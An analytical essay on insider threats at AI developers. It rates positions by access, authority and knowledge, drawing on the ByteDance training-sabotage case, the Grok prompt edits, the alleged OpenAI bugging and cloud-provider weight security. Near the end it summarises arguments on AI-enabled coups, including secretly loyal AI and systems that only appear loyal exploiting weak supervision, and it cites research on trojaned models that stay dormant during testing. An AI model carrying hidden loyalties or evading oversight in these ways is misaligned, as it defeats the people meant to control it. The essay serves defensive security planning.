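ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, dismissed an intern in August 2024 for interfering with model training. It confirmed the dismissal that October, after rumours spread on Chinese social media. In a statement quoted by Futurism, the company said he had "maliciously interfered with the model training tasks" of a research project in its commercial technology team. It denied that he had affected its commercial projects, its online business or its large models.

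The rumours put the damage at more than 8,000 GPUs and millions of dollars. ByteDance called this exaggerated (TechNode, 2024), but it did not disclose the true amount, according to Yicai's *TikTok Owner ByteDance Confirms Intern Sabotaged AI Model Training*.

In November 2024 ByteDance sued the former intern, Tian Keyu, in a Beijing court, demanding 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan for expenses and a public apology, according to Wang and Jin's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m*. The court found that Tian had broken his contract and ordered him to pay about 500,000 yuan, but it rejected the larger claim and the demand for an apology, 凤凰网科技's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026) reports. That article says he also forfeits his intern pay, whereas Tian says the 500,000 yuan equals that pay plus some of the company's legal costs.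 The judgment is unpublished. ByteDance appealed, and the appeal court had not ruled by mid-October 2026.

On a podcast in October 2026, Tian admitted interfering with a colleague's programs and said he accepted the damages. Former colleagues replied in a document, accusing him of much more. 字母榜's *田柯宇“投毒”疑云* (2026), another Chinese news article, compares the two accounts with ByteDance's notices.

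| | Tian | ByteDance | Former colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | About five times in about ten days | June and July 2024 | March to July 2024 |
| Target | One other intern's programs | The team's research tasks | Two projects, one of them a large video model |
| Method | A program that stopped or stalled the other intern's runs | Writing and altering code | Altering shared model files and training software |
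| Motive | Anger at an intern who stopped other people's programs | Dissatisfaction with how the team shared out resources | A shortage of computing power for his own project |

No court has confirmed the colleagues' allegations, and Tian had not publicly answered their document by mid-October. The colleagues say that training on the video model eventually could not run reliably for even two or three hours, and that staff in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle took turns watching it around the clock. They also say Tian attended the meetings where the team looked for the cause. If so, he knew which explanations his colleagues were considering, and so knew more about the defences than an intern's job description would suggest.

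The accounts differ greatly on how serious the damage was, but in all of them an intern could disrupt someone else's training. For corrupting a training run, his position rates (3, 1, 3) for access, authority and knowledge. His access was 3 because his changes took effect on the machines. His authority was only 1 because he ran his own experiments but had no say over other people's. His knowledge was evidently sufficient for a 3, although he says he had GPT, a language model, write the program, so it may have supplied part of the skill. This rating and those for the Grok case are judgements from incomplete public accounts.

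TechNode notes that companies often give interns critical roles. A developer that vets its most senior staff first could easily vet interns last.

### The Grok prompt edits

The xAI case involved edits to the system prompt of Grok, the company's chatbot, rather than training. A system prompt is a set of written instructions that guides the chatbot's answers. Editing it changes the chatbot's behaviour without changing the weights, and restoring the old text undoes the edit.

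On 14 May 2025, Grok began replying to posts on X with claims about "white genocide" in South Africa, even when the posts were about something else (Wiggers, 2025, *xAI blames Grok’s obsession with white genocide on an ‘unauthorized modification’*). The next day, xAI said that someone had changed Grok's prompt without authorization at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. According to the company's statement, which VentureBeat reproduces, the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and violated internal policies. xAI did not name the person or describe their position. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that the company also did not say what had happened to the staff involved.

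xAI already had a review process for prompt changes. It acknowledged that the process had failed to stop this one, without explaining publicly what went wrong. The company promised further checks to prevent employees from changing the prompt without a review. It also began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, where anyone can read them and comment on each change.

xAI had given the same explanation for an incident in February 2025, as The Decoder (2025) notes. If the company is right about both, people changed the live prompt without permission twice in about three months, which suggests a weak process more than one unusual employee. Both explanations rest on xAI's word, however, and a company whose product has embarrassed it has an obvious interest in blaming an unauthorized edit.

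The unknown editor's position rates (3, 2, 3) for altering Grok's behaviour through its prompt. Access is 3 because the editor could reach the live prompt, and authority is 2 because official policy required a reviewer's consent. Knowledge is 3 because the instructions are in ordinary language, so anyone who could open the prompt probably knew enough to change it. Seniority doesn't affect the rating, because Grok would have followed the new text whether an intern or a director had written it.

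### Separation of duties and code review

Separation of duties means dividing a task so that no one person carries out every step. One employee might write a change to a model, another approve it, and a third put it into effect. Two-party authorization is the simplest version. This limits each employee's authority, because the person who writes a change no longer decides whether the company adopts it.

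Code review applies the same idea to software. An engineer proposes a change, and the system shows which lines differ from the current version. A colleague reads them and approves the change or sends it back. A developer can review changes to prompts and training-run settings in the same way. Reviewers usually look for mistakes and assume good faith, so they are more likely to catch a clumsy change than one whose author has disguised its purpose. Even a hasty review leaves a record of who proposed the change and who approved it.

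If company policy requires a second person to review changes to the live prompt, but employees can make changes without that review, they can still do what the policy forbids. Something like this may have happened at xAI, though the company has not said whether the fault was technical or human.

At ByteDance, reviewing a single code repository might not have been enough. The former colleagues allege that Tian altered model files and shared software on the training machines. A developer would need to identify everything a training run depends on and require approval for changes to any of it. 凤凰网科技 similarly concludes that research teams sharing code and clusters cannot rely on mutual trust alone, and need activity records, a way to trace anomalies and clear limits on permissions. This advice holds even if Tian's account is accurate, because an intern should not have been able to stop a colleague's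 run.

Reviews also take time, and a researcher who tries twenty small changes in a day cannot wait for twenty approvals. A sensible rule would let people change their own experiments freely but require approval for changes to anything others depend on. An intern would then keep almost all the freedom the job requires, but could no longer damage a colleague's work by acting alone.

### Permission to read, to change and to approve

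The intern's ratings of (3, 1, 3) are the same as the research scientist's for passing on algorithmic insights. The scientist needs only to read her colleagues' work, while the intern had to change it. A company could cut the intern's permissions to read-only and remove the danger of sabotage, but the same cut would not stop the scientist. A single figure for access hides this, so it is better to rate three permissions separately:

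- **Read:** opening or copying the thing in question.
- **Change:** altering, stopping or deleting it.
- **Approve:** letting a proposed change take effect.

On the same scale of 0 to 3, a 2 for change means that the person can prepare a change but someone must approve it, and a 3 means that the change takes effect without approval. One person can therefore do the damage alone if their rating for change is 3, or if it is 2 and they may approve their own work. Someone who can only approve has to wait for another person to propose something harmful.

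| Position | Read | Change | Approve | Could one person do the damage? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The intern, on any of the accounts | 3 | 3 | 0 | Yes |
| The intern, if changes to shared files and other people's runs needed approval | 3 | 2 | 0 | No |
| The Grok editor, under xAI's official policy | 3 | 2 | Unknown | Only by approving their own edit |
| The Grok editor in practice, on xAI's account | 3 | 3 | Unknown | Yes |
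| A member of the public, since xAI published the prompts | 3 | 0 | 0 | No |

The two rows for the Grok editor differ by one point because xAI's systems allowed more than its policy did. An auditor who read only the policy would have recorded a score of 2. To find the 3, the auditor would have to check whether the live system blocks unapproved edits.

xAI let everyone read the prompts when it published them, but it didn't let anyone new change them. Publication makes an unwanted edit easier to notice, provided the published text matches the live one. A single rating for read and write access would have risen for millions of strangers, even though they pose no additional threat to the prompt. For theft of model weights, however, read access is the dangerous kind.

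Approval rules affect how many engineers could make a harmful edit alone. Suppose 12 engineers can change a live prompt and 4 of them can also approve changes. With no review, any of the 12 could make a harmful edit alone. If the company introduces a review but lets people approve their own work, 4 still could. If the software rejects self-approval, none could, and an insider would need a second person who is willing or careless. Of the 66 possible pairs among the 12 engineers, 38 include at least one approver. Reducing the approvers from 4 to 2 lowers this to 21 pairs, but those two must then read every change, and overworked reviewers may approve too quickly.

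### Error, zeal and malice

These ratings treat a saboteur, an overzealous employee and someone who mistypes a command as the same problem. For prevention this is mostly an advantage, because the same review can stop both malicious and mistaken edits, and the company need not guess anyone's motives beforehand. After an incident, however, the company has to decide whether to retrain, dismiss or report the person, and the ratings are of little use for that decision.

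星岛头条's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026) reports a criminal case in Beijing in which an engineer surnamed Wang deleted 89 terabytes of another department's training material and models in September 2024. His own department had told its staff weeks earlier that they would lose access to the old cluster, but his login still worked. The deletion ran for 17 hours before maintenance staff stopped it. Wang said he had thought nobody needed the data. Prosecutors found messages in which he had agreed to let an acquaintance secretly use the company's computing power, and concluded that he deleted the data to make space for that person's model. A court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison, and his appeal failed.

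Wang's permissions would have been exactly the same if he had made an honest mistake. The evidence of motive came from his private messages.

Tian says he acted deliberately, out of zeal. By his account, another intern was stopping colleagues' programs and complaints to the team's leader had changed nothing, so he responded with what he calls a simple kind of justice. He concedes that this was wrong. Asked by the interviewer whether his conduct resembled the other intern's, he said it did not, because the other intern had administrator permissions and acted more openly. If that is true, both could stop other people's runs and would rate 3 for change, but only the other intern had the company's permission. Rating official authority separately from technical permission records this difference, though it does not assess whether either intern's reasons were good.

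Records can at least narrow down who made a change. Tian's former colleagues say that when they found altered code on one machine, its login history listed only the owner and Tian. To judge intent, investigators would also need to know how often the changes occurred and whether anyone tried to conceal them. Tian and his former colleagues disagree most on these points. For the Grok edits, the public has neither the records nor the editor's explanation.

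Sometimes it is unclear whether anyone interfered at all. When The Decoder reported that Grok had also questioned the number of people killed in the Holocaust, xAI had not clarified whether the May edit was responsible. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), a report on a US intelligence research programme about hidden sabotage, describes the same uncertainty in models that someone may have corrupted during training. It finds that models can pick up exploitable flaws from ordinary training data, which makes a flawed model hard to distinguish from an attacked one. It adds that deliberate sabotage can remain dormant during normal testing, and that defenders cannot yet be certain they have removed it completely. A developer therefore has more reason to restrict who can change its weights and training data than who can change its prompts, even though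 a bad prompt edit will usually embarrass it sooner.

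## People who obtain more than their position gives: two cases from 2026

Two incidents in 2026 cast doubt on rating insiders by position, which assumes that a job determines what its holder can reach and know. US prosecutors accuse an OpenAI engineer of hiding a recording device in a room he had no permission to enter. People without authorization reportedly gained access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a contractor.

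### The recording device at OpenAI

Abdulrahman Alfozan joined OpenAI in July 2025 as an engineer on its product team, according to The National's *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (2026). Prosecutors say he hid an audio recorder behind a television in a conference room where executives met. Meetings there often covered proprietary research, product plans and dealings with governments, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). The department says he had no authority to enter the room or join the meetings held there.

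The dates below come from the criminal complaint and official statements, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026) and The Times of Israel's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Alleged event |
|---|---|
| 17 August to 16 September | Alfozan asks a workplace tool about meeting rooms, calendars and where executives meet |
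| September | Cameras record him near the room on nearly a dozen occasions |
| About 28 September | He installs the device |
| 30 September | OpenAI staff find it |
| 5 October | He enters the room and looks behind the television; security staff find a similar device in his bag |
| 9 October | The FBI arrests him |

OpenAI dismissed Alfozan and said it had "no indications" that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026), his first lawyer, William Pernik, stressed that the government had charged him under a federal recording statute, not with acting as a foreign agent. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty.

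Magistrate Judge Alex Tse refused bail on 19 October because he considered Alfozan a serious flight risk, according to Metz and Mekelburg's *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail*. On 24 November he ordered Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond and said, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now." The trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to ask for a delay, according to the Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*.

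The two sides disagree about what he obtained. In its bail motion, the defence said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026). At the November hearing, a prosecutor said investigators had recovered 540 recordings from one of his devices, dozens of them allegedly of meetings at OpenAI, and had found trade-secret material on his computer. Both statements could be true, because an engineer may have trade secrets on a computer without having stolen them. His current lawyer, David Rizk, expects most or all of the government's concerns to prove unfounded.

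OpenAI's October statement doesn't settle the matter either, because it covers weights, source code and customer data but not what executives say in a meeting. According to Engadget's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*, prosecutors said in a November court filing that some recordings contained "what may be trade secrets" and that the employee's phone held images of a partnership document marked confidential. Neither claim contradicts OpenAI's statement.

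It is also unclear whether the device behind the television recorded anything useful. OpenAI recovered no files from the device's memory card. Prosecutors date the recordings of OpenAI meetings to various points in September, but if the device was installed on about the 28th, as alleged, it cannot have made any earlier recordings. Those could have come from another device, or from meetings he attended as part of his job.

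### The engineer's rating on paper and as alleged

The harmful act being rated is passing on what executives discussed in that room. Alfozan's job alone might give him (1, 0, 1) for access, authority and knowledge, because he could enter the building and look up some information about rooms, had no say over the meetings, and as an engineer on the product team would know fragments of the company's plans. If the allegations are true, the rating becomes (3, 0, 2), because he could reach the room and leave a device there, and he knew where executives met. His knowledge would rise to 3 only if he also heard what they said. These ratings, and those for the Anthropic case, are judgements based on incomplete accounts.

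The job rating could be wrong for two reasons. The room may have been well protected, in which case he went beyond what his position gave him. Or its door may have opened to anyone in the building, in which case his position had always given him more access than company policy allowed. That would resemble the gap between policy and practice behind the Grok prompt edits. An auditor could find out which by trying the door with an ordinary employee's badge.

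His authority is 0 in both ratings. Nobody had to obey him or approve anything for the alleged plan to work, so a company that watched people with formal power most closely would have had little reason to look at him.

### Physical nearness

Lists of computer permissions don't cover what people learn by being in the office. Someone who works beside a research team can overhear its results, see its whiteboards and notice which projects have suddenly become urgent. Executives' assistants, who could also book the OpenAI conference room, may learn a great deal this way in their normal work.

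The nuclear rules account for physical proximity better than most schemes for AI developers do. The IAEA includes physical entry in its definition of access, and the US Department of Energy counts proximity to nuclear material as access even if the person never touches it. An AI developer could do the same by rating each position on the places its holder can enter as well as the systems they can use. A product engineer whose desk is on the executives' floor would then have a higher access rating than a colleague in another building with the same system permissions.

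If a developer used this method to give a 3 to everyone within earshot of a valuable conversation, much of its headquarters staff would be in the top category. Moving the conversation would be easier. If executives discuss the most sensitive subjects only in a few rooms with controlled doors, the company needs to restrict and record entry to those rooms rather than reclassify hundreds of people. A controlled door lowers access from 3 to 2 if a visitor needs someone else's permission to enter.

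OpenAI added a camera to the room after it found the device. Like other monitoring, the camera does not change access ratings, because people who could enter the room still can. According to the complaint, the new camera recorded Alfozan entering the room on 5 October.

Visitors also gain knowledge from being in the room. Prosecutors say OpenAI executives met government officials there around the time someone installed the device, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*. An official at such a meeting may have no account on any OpenAI system, and so score 0 for access to files, but would still leave knowing what the executives had said.

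### Search tools and scattered documents

Prosecutors say Alfozan used a "productivity tool" to ask about building addresses, room capacities, calendars and the locations of "leadership and exec". The Justice Department did not name the tool. The questions were in conversational language, for example "can you list today's meeting in this room", which suggests the tool was an AI assistant connected to company information. Prosecutors also say they found internal searches about OpenAI's meetings with Saudi government officials.

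Each answer may have been harmless by itself. Employees need to find meeting rooms and read calendars. But together the answers could show where the company's leaders would be and which outsiders they would meet. The IAEA recommends dividing sensitive information into separately controlled pieces to prevent this, but a search tool can reassemble the pieces for anyone allowed to see each of them.

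Suppose that 12 useful entries are scattered across 6,000 pages that an employee may read. At two minutes a page, reading everything would take 200 hours, or five working weeks. A tool that finds the 12 entries would cut this to 24 minutes of reading. The tool does not change the employee's permissions, so an access rating based on permissions would stay the same. But a knowledge rating of 1 that was accurate before could become a 2 or 3 on the day the company introduces the tool.

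The same happens to code, as in OpenAI's shared repository. In both places, the effort of searching by hand had served as a safeguard, though the company had probably never listed it as one. Restricting the tool to documents each user may already open is necessary but would not restore this safeguard. The company would also have to decide which collections the tool may search together. For instance, it could let the tool find a free room but not list who is meeting in the others.

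Search tools can record what people ask, which is an advantage over corridor conversations. Prosecutors dated Alfozan's alleged questions to a period of about a month. If a company's tool keeps such records, they are better evidence of what an employee has learned than a job description is.

They are much weaker as a warning. Suppose a company has 4,000 employees, and 1 in 50 innocently asks where executives meet in a given month. An alert for such questions would flag 80 innocent people along with one spy. If the company also checked who had repeatedly been near the room without a meeting there, and 1 in 20 of those innocent people had, 4 of them would remain. That is few enough to investigate, but the company would have to combine records of its whole staff's searches and movements, and many employees would reasonably object.

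According to the complaint, someone also used an account associated with Alfozan's wife to ask an outside chatbot about building and concealing a recorder. An engineer might not have needed the help, but a chatbot could give someone less skilled knowledge that neither the job nor the employer's tools provide, and the employer would have no record of it.

### Access through a contractor

In April 2026, unauthorized users who had no position at Anthropic reportedly gained access to Mythos Preview through one of the company's third-party contractors. Their reported use of the model does not imply that they could copy its weights.

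The table gives ratings for the users on the assumption that they could only question the model, alongside those for Alfozan.

| Person | Act | On paper | If the account is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alfozan | Passing on what executives discussed | (1, 0, 1) | (3, 0, 2), or (3, 0, 3) if he heard the discussions |
| Unauthorized users | Misusing Mythos Preview | (0, 0, 2) | (3, 0, 2) |
| Unauthorized users | Copying its weights | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |

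For misuse, the users' access rises from 0 to 3 even though no one at Anthropic gave them a job or approved their accounts. Their knowledge stays at 2 because questioning a model takes only ordinary language, though getting dangerous help from it may take more skill.

The IAEA's definition of insiders includes vendors, contractors and inspectors who have authorized access. It therefore covers the contractor's staff if Anthropic had authorized them to use the model, but not the unauthorized users to whom the access passed. A developer that rated only its own employees would have missed both groups, and one that also rated its contractors' staff would still have missed the unauthorized users.

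In the take-grant model, a contractor that may create accounts for its own staff holds a right it can grant to others. If a developer approves five contractors and each may admit up to 30 people, the developer's list of approved contractors has five names, but as many as 150 people can use the developer's AI model. If the contractors may also admit subcontractors, the developer cannot calculate the total from its own records. The developer could regain control by issuing every account itself, each to a named person, and letting contractors request access but not grant it.

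Even that would not solve the problem Miller and Shapiro describe, of people passing on what they can access. A contractor's employee with a properly issued account could ask the model questions for a friend. The friend would not appear on any list of accounts, so the developer would have to watch for use that does not fit the contractor's work.

The type of access matters as much as the number of people who have it. RUSI's matrix for outside evaluators rates each type of access separately, and a developer could do the same for contractors. For example, a firm that only tests a model's answers doesn't need its weights, and one that repairs the cluster may not need to query the model.

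### When ratings need revising

The alleged events at OpenAI took 44 days, beginning with the first question to the tool on 17 August and ending with the discovery of the device on 30 September. A yearly review of positions, as the SL5 draft proposes, would have had about a 12 per cent chance (44/365) of falling within that period. A review every 31 days, the longest interval the Nuclear Regulatory Commission allows for access lists at power plants, would have fallen within it at least once.

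But a monthly review would probably not have caught this. Nothing in the allegations suggests that Alfozan's job or official permissions changed during those weeks, so a reviewer who compared the two would have reached the same rating as before. Frequent reviews are good at finding permissions that people no longer need, but they are much less useful when the permissions stay the same and the surroundings change.

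A developer should therefore keep the monthly review and add another after any event that could raise many ratings at once. These cases suggest three such events: a new search tool or a wider collection for it to search, an office move that puts people near more sensitive work, and a contract that lets another company admit users. Someone has to think through what a new tool lets people find out, because comparing permissions would not show it.

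### Positions, persons and sessions

The three attributes suit different units of classification. Authority belongs to the position, because when a manager leaves, the power to approve requests passes to the successor. Knowledge belongs to the person, who takes it to the next job. Access can change from hour to hour, so it is often best classified by work session, the period between signing in and signing out.

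If a contractor's engineer spends two hours repairing the weight store, a rating for the position would have to be 3 all week, which exaggerates the danger, or 0, which ignores the repair. A rating for the session would be 3 during the repair and 0 afterwards, if the time limit holds. The company can then assign someone to watch that session instead of watching the engineer all week. What the engineer learned during the repair goes in a personal record, because the engineer still knows it after the session ends.

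A company that keeps records of what each person knows could easily start adding facts about who they are, a risk it avoids by rating positions instead. Pernik urged the public not to make assumptions about Alfozan because of his Saudi nationality. Prosecutors have cited his messages with a member of the Saudi royal family, who they say tried to recruit him for an AI project in Saudi Arabia. He denies stealing trade secrets for the country, and prosecutors told the court in November that they knew of no evidence that he had acted as a foreign agent. Foreign contacts may be relevant to vetting, which concerns willingness, but they don't change what someone can reach or understand. A personal record for rating knowledge should list only the projects a person has worked on, the restricted documents they have opened and the sensitive meetings they have attended.

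Compiling even these records by hand for every employee would be expensive. A developer might save money by keeping them only for positions that already rate 2 or 3 on some attribute. That would cover research scientists and cluster administrators but could miss an engineer rated (1, 0, 1) for the executives' discussions. It would be safer for software to keep a basic record for everyone, including contractors, and for security staff to open an individual's record only for a stated reason and with a second person's approval.

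## Executives, at the developer and at its cloud providers

At an AI developer, executives decide how to limit the permissions of the engineers below them. The chief executive may have no login to the cluster and may never have opened a weight file, but can give instructions to everyone with that access.

The ratings below are judgements about a chief executive at a developer with ordinary controls. She uses the newest internal model and may ask for any research report, though she usually reads only the summary. Company policy restricts transfers of the weights, but she may grant exceptions.

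| Act | Access | Authority | Knowledge of the asset | Knowledge of the defences | Could she do it without a willing accomplice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying model weights | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 | Yes, if staff believe her order is legitimate |
| Passing on algorithmic insights | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | Yes for the outlines, but others would have to supply the details |
| Corrupting a model or training run | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 | Yes for halting a run, but not for a hidden change to a model |
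| Misusing an internal model | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | Yes |

Her ratings for copying weights are nearly the reverse of the cluster administrator's, which are 3 for access and 1 for authority. Like the IAEA's headquarters manager, she would depend on staff who carry out her order in good faith. She knows what every team is working on and which results matter most, although she could reproduce few of them. She could still give away an insight that can be explained in a sentence.

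An executive can use her authority in place of access only when her orders look ordinary. If she told engineers to copy a model to a new data centre, they would have little reason for suspicion, because developers often move models. She would need willing accomplices to hide a flaw in a model, because the engineers she told to do it would know that something was wrong.

### Orders, exceptions, reviewers and budgets

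An executive can use authority in place of access in at least four ways.

| What the executive does | What changes | A check that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Orders a transfer of the weights | Nobody's permissions, since authorized staff use the access they already have | A written reason, with a copy to someone outside her chain of command |
| Approves an exception to a rule | One person's access rises, for instance from 2 to 3 | An expiry date |
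| Changes who reviews sensitive actions | No rating on paper, but the second approval may stop being independent | Notice to the board before she removes a reviewer |
| Sets the security budget | No rating at all, but the chance of detection falls | Regular reports to the board on what security staff could not cover |

Monitoring is a poor defence against an improper order to make a transfer. The logs would show the right people using the right permissions, and they rarely record the reason for a transfer, which would be the only thing wrong with it.

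The budget is the least direct of the four. Suppose six analysts each examine 40 security alerts a day, covering all 240 that arrive. If the executive cuts the team to two, 160 alerts a day go unread. No administrator's permissions change, so an auditor comparing them with last year's would find nothing to report.

Executives also need these powers for legitimate reasons, such as moving models out of a flooded data centre or replacing a careless reviewer. A developer could therefore let an executive tighten a safeguard alone and require a second approval only for loosening one. For example, an executive could halt a training run alone but would need a second approval to give a new partner access to the weights.

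### Feigned and borrowed authority

Unlike access, authority can be exploited by someone who only claims to have it. If a person with an authority rating of 0 falsely claims to be acting on the chief executive's orders, staff who believe the claim will respond as if the rating were 3. The danger depends partly on the chief executive's habits. If she often sends urgent requests by chat and dislikes questions, a false request will look much like a real one.

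The usual remedy is for staff to confirm an unusual instruction with the person who supposedly gave it, through a channel the staff already know. This works only if executives accept the delay. A junior employee who was once reprimanded for checking will probably not check again.

A real executive can also claim an approval that someone else never gave. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, described such an incident in sworn video testimony for Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports her saying that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, once wrongly told her that the legal team had cleared a new model to bypass an internal safety board, which reviews models before release. Asked whether she believed Altman was telling the truth, she answered "no". *Sam Altman vs Elon Musk* (Ratnam, 2026) reports that she later checked with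 Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's general counsel, and found that his account did not match Altman's.

Searches of the press coverage found no reply from Altman on this point. The claim also rests on one witness, Murati, who now runs a competing company. But she testified under oath, and told the court she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive after the board removed him in 2023 (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026). A jury rejected Musk's suit later in May (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). The suit concerned OpenAI's move away from its non-profit origins, so the verdict neither supports nor refutes what Murati said about the safety board.

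Murati's testimony shows at most that Altman gave a false account of what the lawyers had decided, and he may have misunderstood them. It is therefore not solid evidence that an executive bypassed a safeguard. Murati sensibly checked with the lawyer whose approval Altman had cited. A developer could make such checks routine by having approvers record their own decisions, so that nobody has to rely on a colleague's report.

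### Why a second approver may defer

Two-party authorization should lower an executive's authority from 3 to 2, but only if the second person is willing to refuse. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) describes a fictional co-founder who leads security at a developer. A colleague approves his improper request because the co-founder is known to be careful. The paper also cites a real case of such trust, that of Robert Hanssen, a highly regarded FBI agent who spied for the KGB before his arrest in 2001. When specialists found password-cracking software on his computer, a security manager accepted his explanation and nobody took further action.

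Hanssen's reputation protected him, though he was not the manager's superior. An approver whose job depends on the person asking has another reason to agree. A developer can look for this problem by listing who appoints whom, much as the take-grant model represents who can pass rights to whom. Suppose a transfer of weights needs signatures from both the head of security and the custodian of the weights. If the chief executive appoints the head of security, who appoints the custodian, both signers' jobs depend on her.

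If the custodian instead reported to a board committee, one signature would be independent of the executive, and her rating would fall to 2. A third signature from another of her subordinates would add little. The same applies to the people who open staff records or review logs.

### Leaders who could misuse a whole AI project

An executive might also use the company's AI to seize political power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that a small group could use advanced AI to take over a country. Forethought, the research organisation where Davidson works, lists leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials among the people most likely to try. Its summary, *AI-enabled coups*, adds that such a coup could occur even in an established democracy.

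The argument starts from the fact that rulers depend on other people. Even a dictator needs soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse an order. AI systems could remove that dependence if they surpassed the best human experts in weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. Davidson and colleagues identify three risk factors:

- **Singular loyalty:** leaders could make a workforce of AI systems loyal to them alone.
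- **Secret loyalty:** AI systems could serve someone's interests in ways that others would find hard to detect.
- **Exclusive access:** a few people could be the only ones able to use the most dangerous capabilities.

An executive's authority is weaker than its rating of 3 suggests when the people who carry out her orders might recognise them as harmful. Obedient AI systems would remove this limit. They would also supply the access and skill she lacks, so her low access (rated 0) and limited knowledge (rated 1) would offer little protection.

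One objection is that the argument assumes AI that exceeds the best experts in several fields at once. AI skilled only in cyber offence would not let a company's leader control territory or command an army. A would-be usurper would also face rival companies and governments with capable AI of their own. Davidson and colleagues partly answer this by considering concentration between projects as well as within them, since a leader whose project was far ahead would face weaker opposition. The size of a developer's lead is therefore relevant to how closely others should watch its executives.

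The leader might also lose control of the AI. Someone who uses AI systems to overcome human opposition has fewer people left to supervise those systems, and a system that only appeared loyal could exploit this. This risk might deter a cautious leader, but it makes a reckless leader's attempt more dangerous for everyone else.

No incident has tested this argument, so it supports taking precautions more strongly than it supports any estimate of the risk. Several of the precautions take little effort. For example, if a developer records how its executives use the strongest internal models and lets someone they don't control read the record, exclusive access becomes harder to conceal.

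### The dispute over Anthropic's cloud providers

A developer's own executives are not the only ones who might order a transfer of its weights. Anthropic makes its models available through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose data centres run them. In November 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, argued that this put the company in breach of its own policy. The argument in Habryka's *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025) has these steps:

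1. Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to being highly protected against most attackers' attempts to steal weights, and it listed corporate espionage teams among those attackers.
2. The weights are present on machines in the cloud companies' data centres.
3. A senior executive at one of those companies could order its staff to take the weights, and the staff would have physical access to the machines.
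4. Anthropic probably could not prevent this, so it was probably not meeting its commitment.

Habryka did not call Anthropic's choice especially reckless. He guessed a 50 per cent chance that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of such a theft, and about a 6 per cent chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. He compared the scandal that would result to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests.

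Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every environment where it deployed models, including the cloud, and had made no exceptions. He said he could not discuss specific partnerships. According to Habryka, Clinton later wrote that the May 2025 update to the policy, which excluded sophisticated insiders, addressed the concern.

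Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, gave a similar answer. He said the threat was out of scope. He doubted that the cloud companies had teams for stealing from partners or that their executives would approve a theft, at least until AI became far more capable. His main concern at that level of capability was individual terrorists or small groups, so he thought protection against most opportunistic attackers was enough. He also agreed to argue for clearer wording in the next version.

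Much of this exchange is about whether executives would be willing to steal a model. An executive who stole a customer's model would risk prison and the loss of every other cloud customer's trust, which is a good reason to expect few attempts. But Anthropic committed to withstanding certain kinds of attacker, however strong their motive. Karnofsky's doubts about motive are therefore a better argument for excluding the threat from the policy than for claiming that the policy already excluded it.

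Participants in the discussion disagreed about whether the theft could succeed. One argued that well-built cloud systems give the provider's own staff no way to read a customer's data, and cited an independent review of Amazon's systems. Habryka doubted that current protections would withstand people with unlimited physical access. Outsiders cannot settle the question from public documents because Anthropic does not describe its arrangements with each provider.

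### Whether "insider" covers a cloud executive

The dispute over wording is easier to resolve because it depends on which of a few meanings is intended. The table applies these meanings to a technician who can touch the machines but isn't authorized to handle the weights, and to an executive who could give the technician an order.

| Meaning of the term | Cloud technician | Cloud executive | Did Anthropic's commitment cover them? |
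|---|---|---|---|
| An insider is an employee of Anthropic | Outsider | Outsider | Yes, as corporate espionage |
| A sophisticated insider has, or can request, access to systems that process weights | Sophisticated insider | Sophisticated insider, if access to the machines counts | No |
| A sophisticated insider has authorized access to the weights themselves | Not a sophisticated insider | A sophisticated insider only if authorized | Yes, except for anyone authorized |
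| An insider has authorized access to premises, systems or sensitive information | Insider | Insider | The definition does not decide this |

Habryka defended the meaning in the top row and said that almost everyone he asked agreed with him. The wording of version 2.2 is closest to the next row. Habryka estimated that this wording would make 2,000 to 3,000 people sophisticated insiders, 20 to 60 times the 50 to 100 that he and others had expected. Karnofsky thought there would be fewer authorized people at partner companies than at Anthropic.

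Karnofsky later explained that he had meant people with authorized access to the weights, and was not sure why the policy used broader words. His impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against partners' employees who had physical access but no such authorization, though he said that the judgement was not his to make and that he did not know every detail. Habryka replied that his original criticism then applied again, because the exclusion would not cover most cloud executives. Anthropic does not have to stop these executives under the second reading, but it does under the third.

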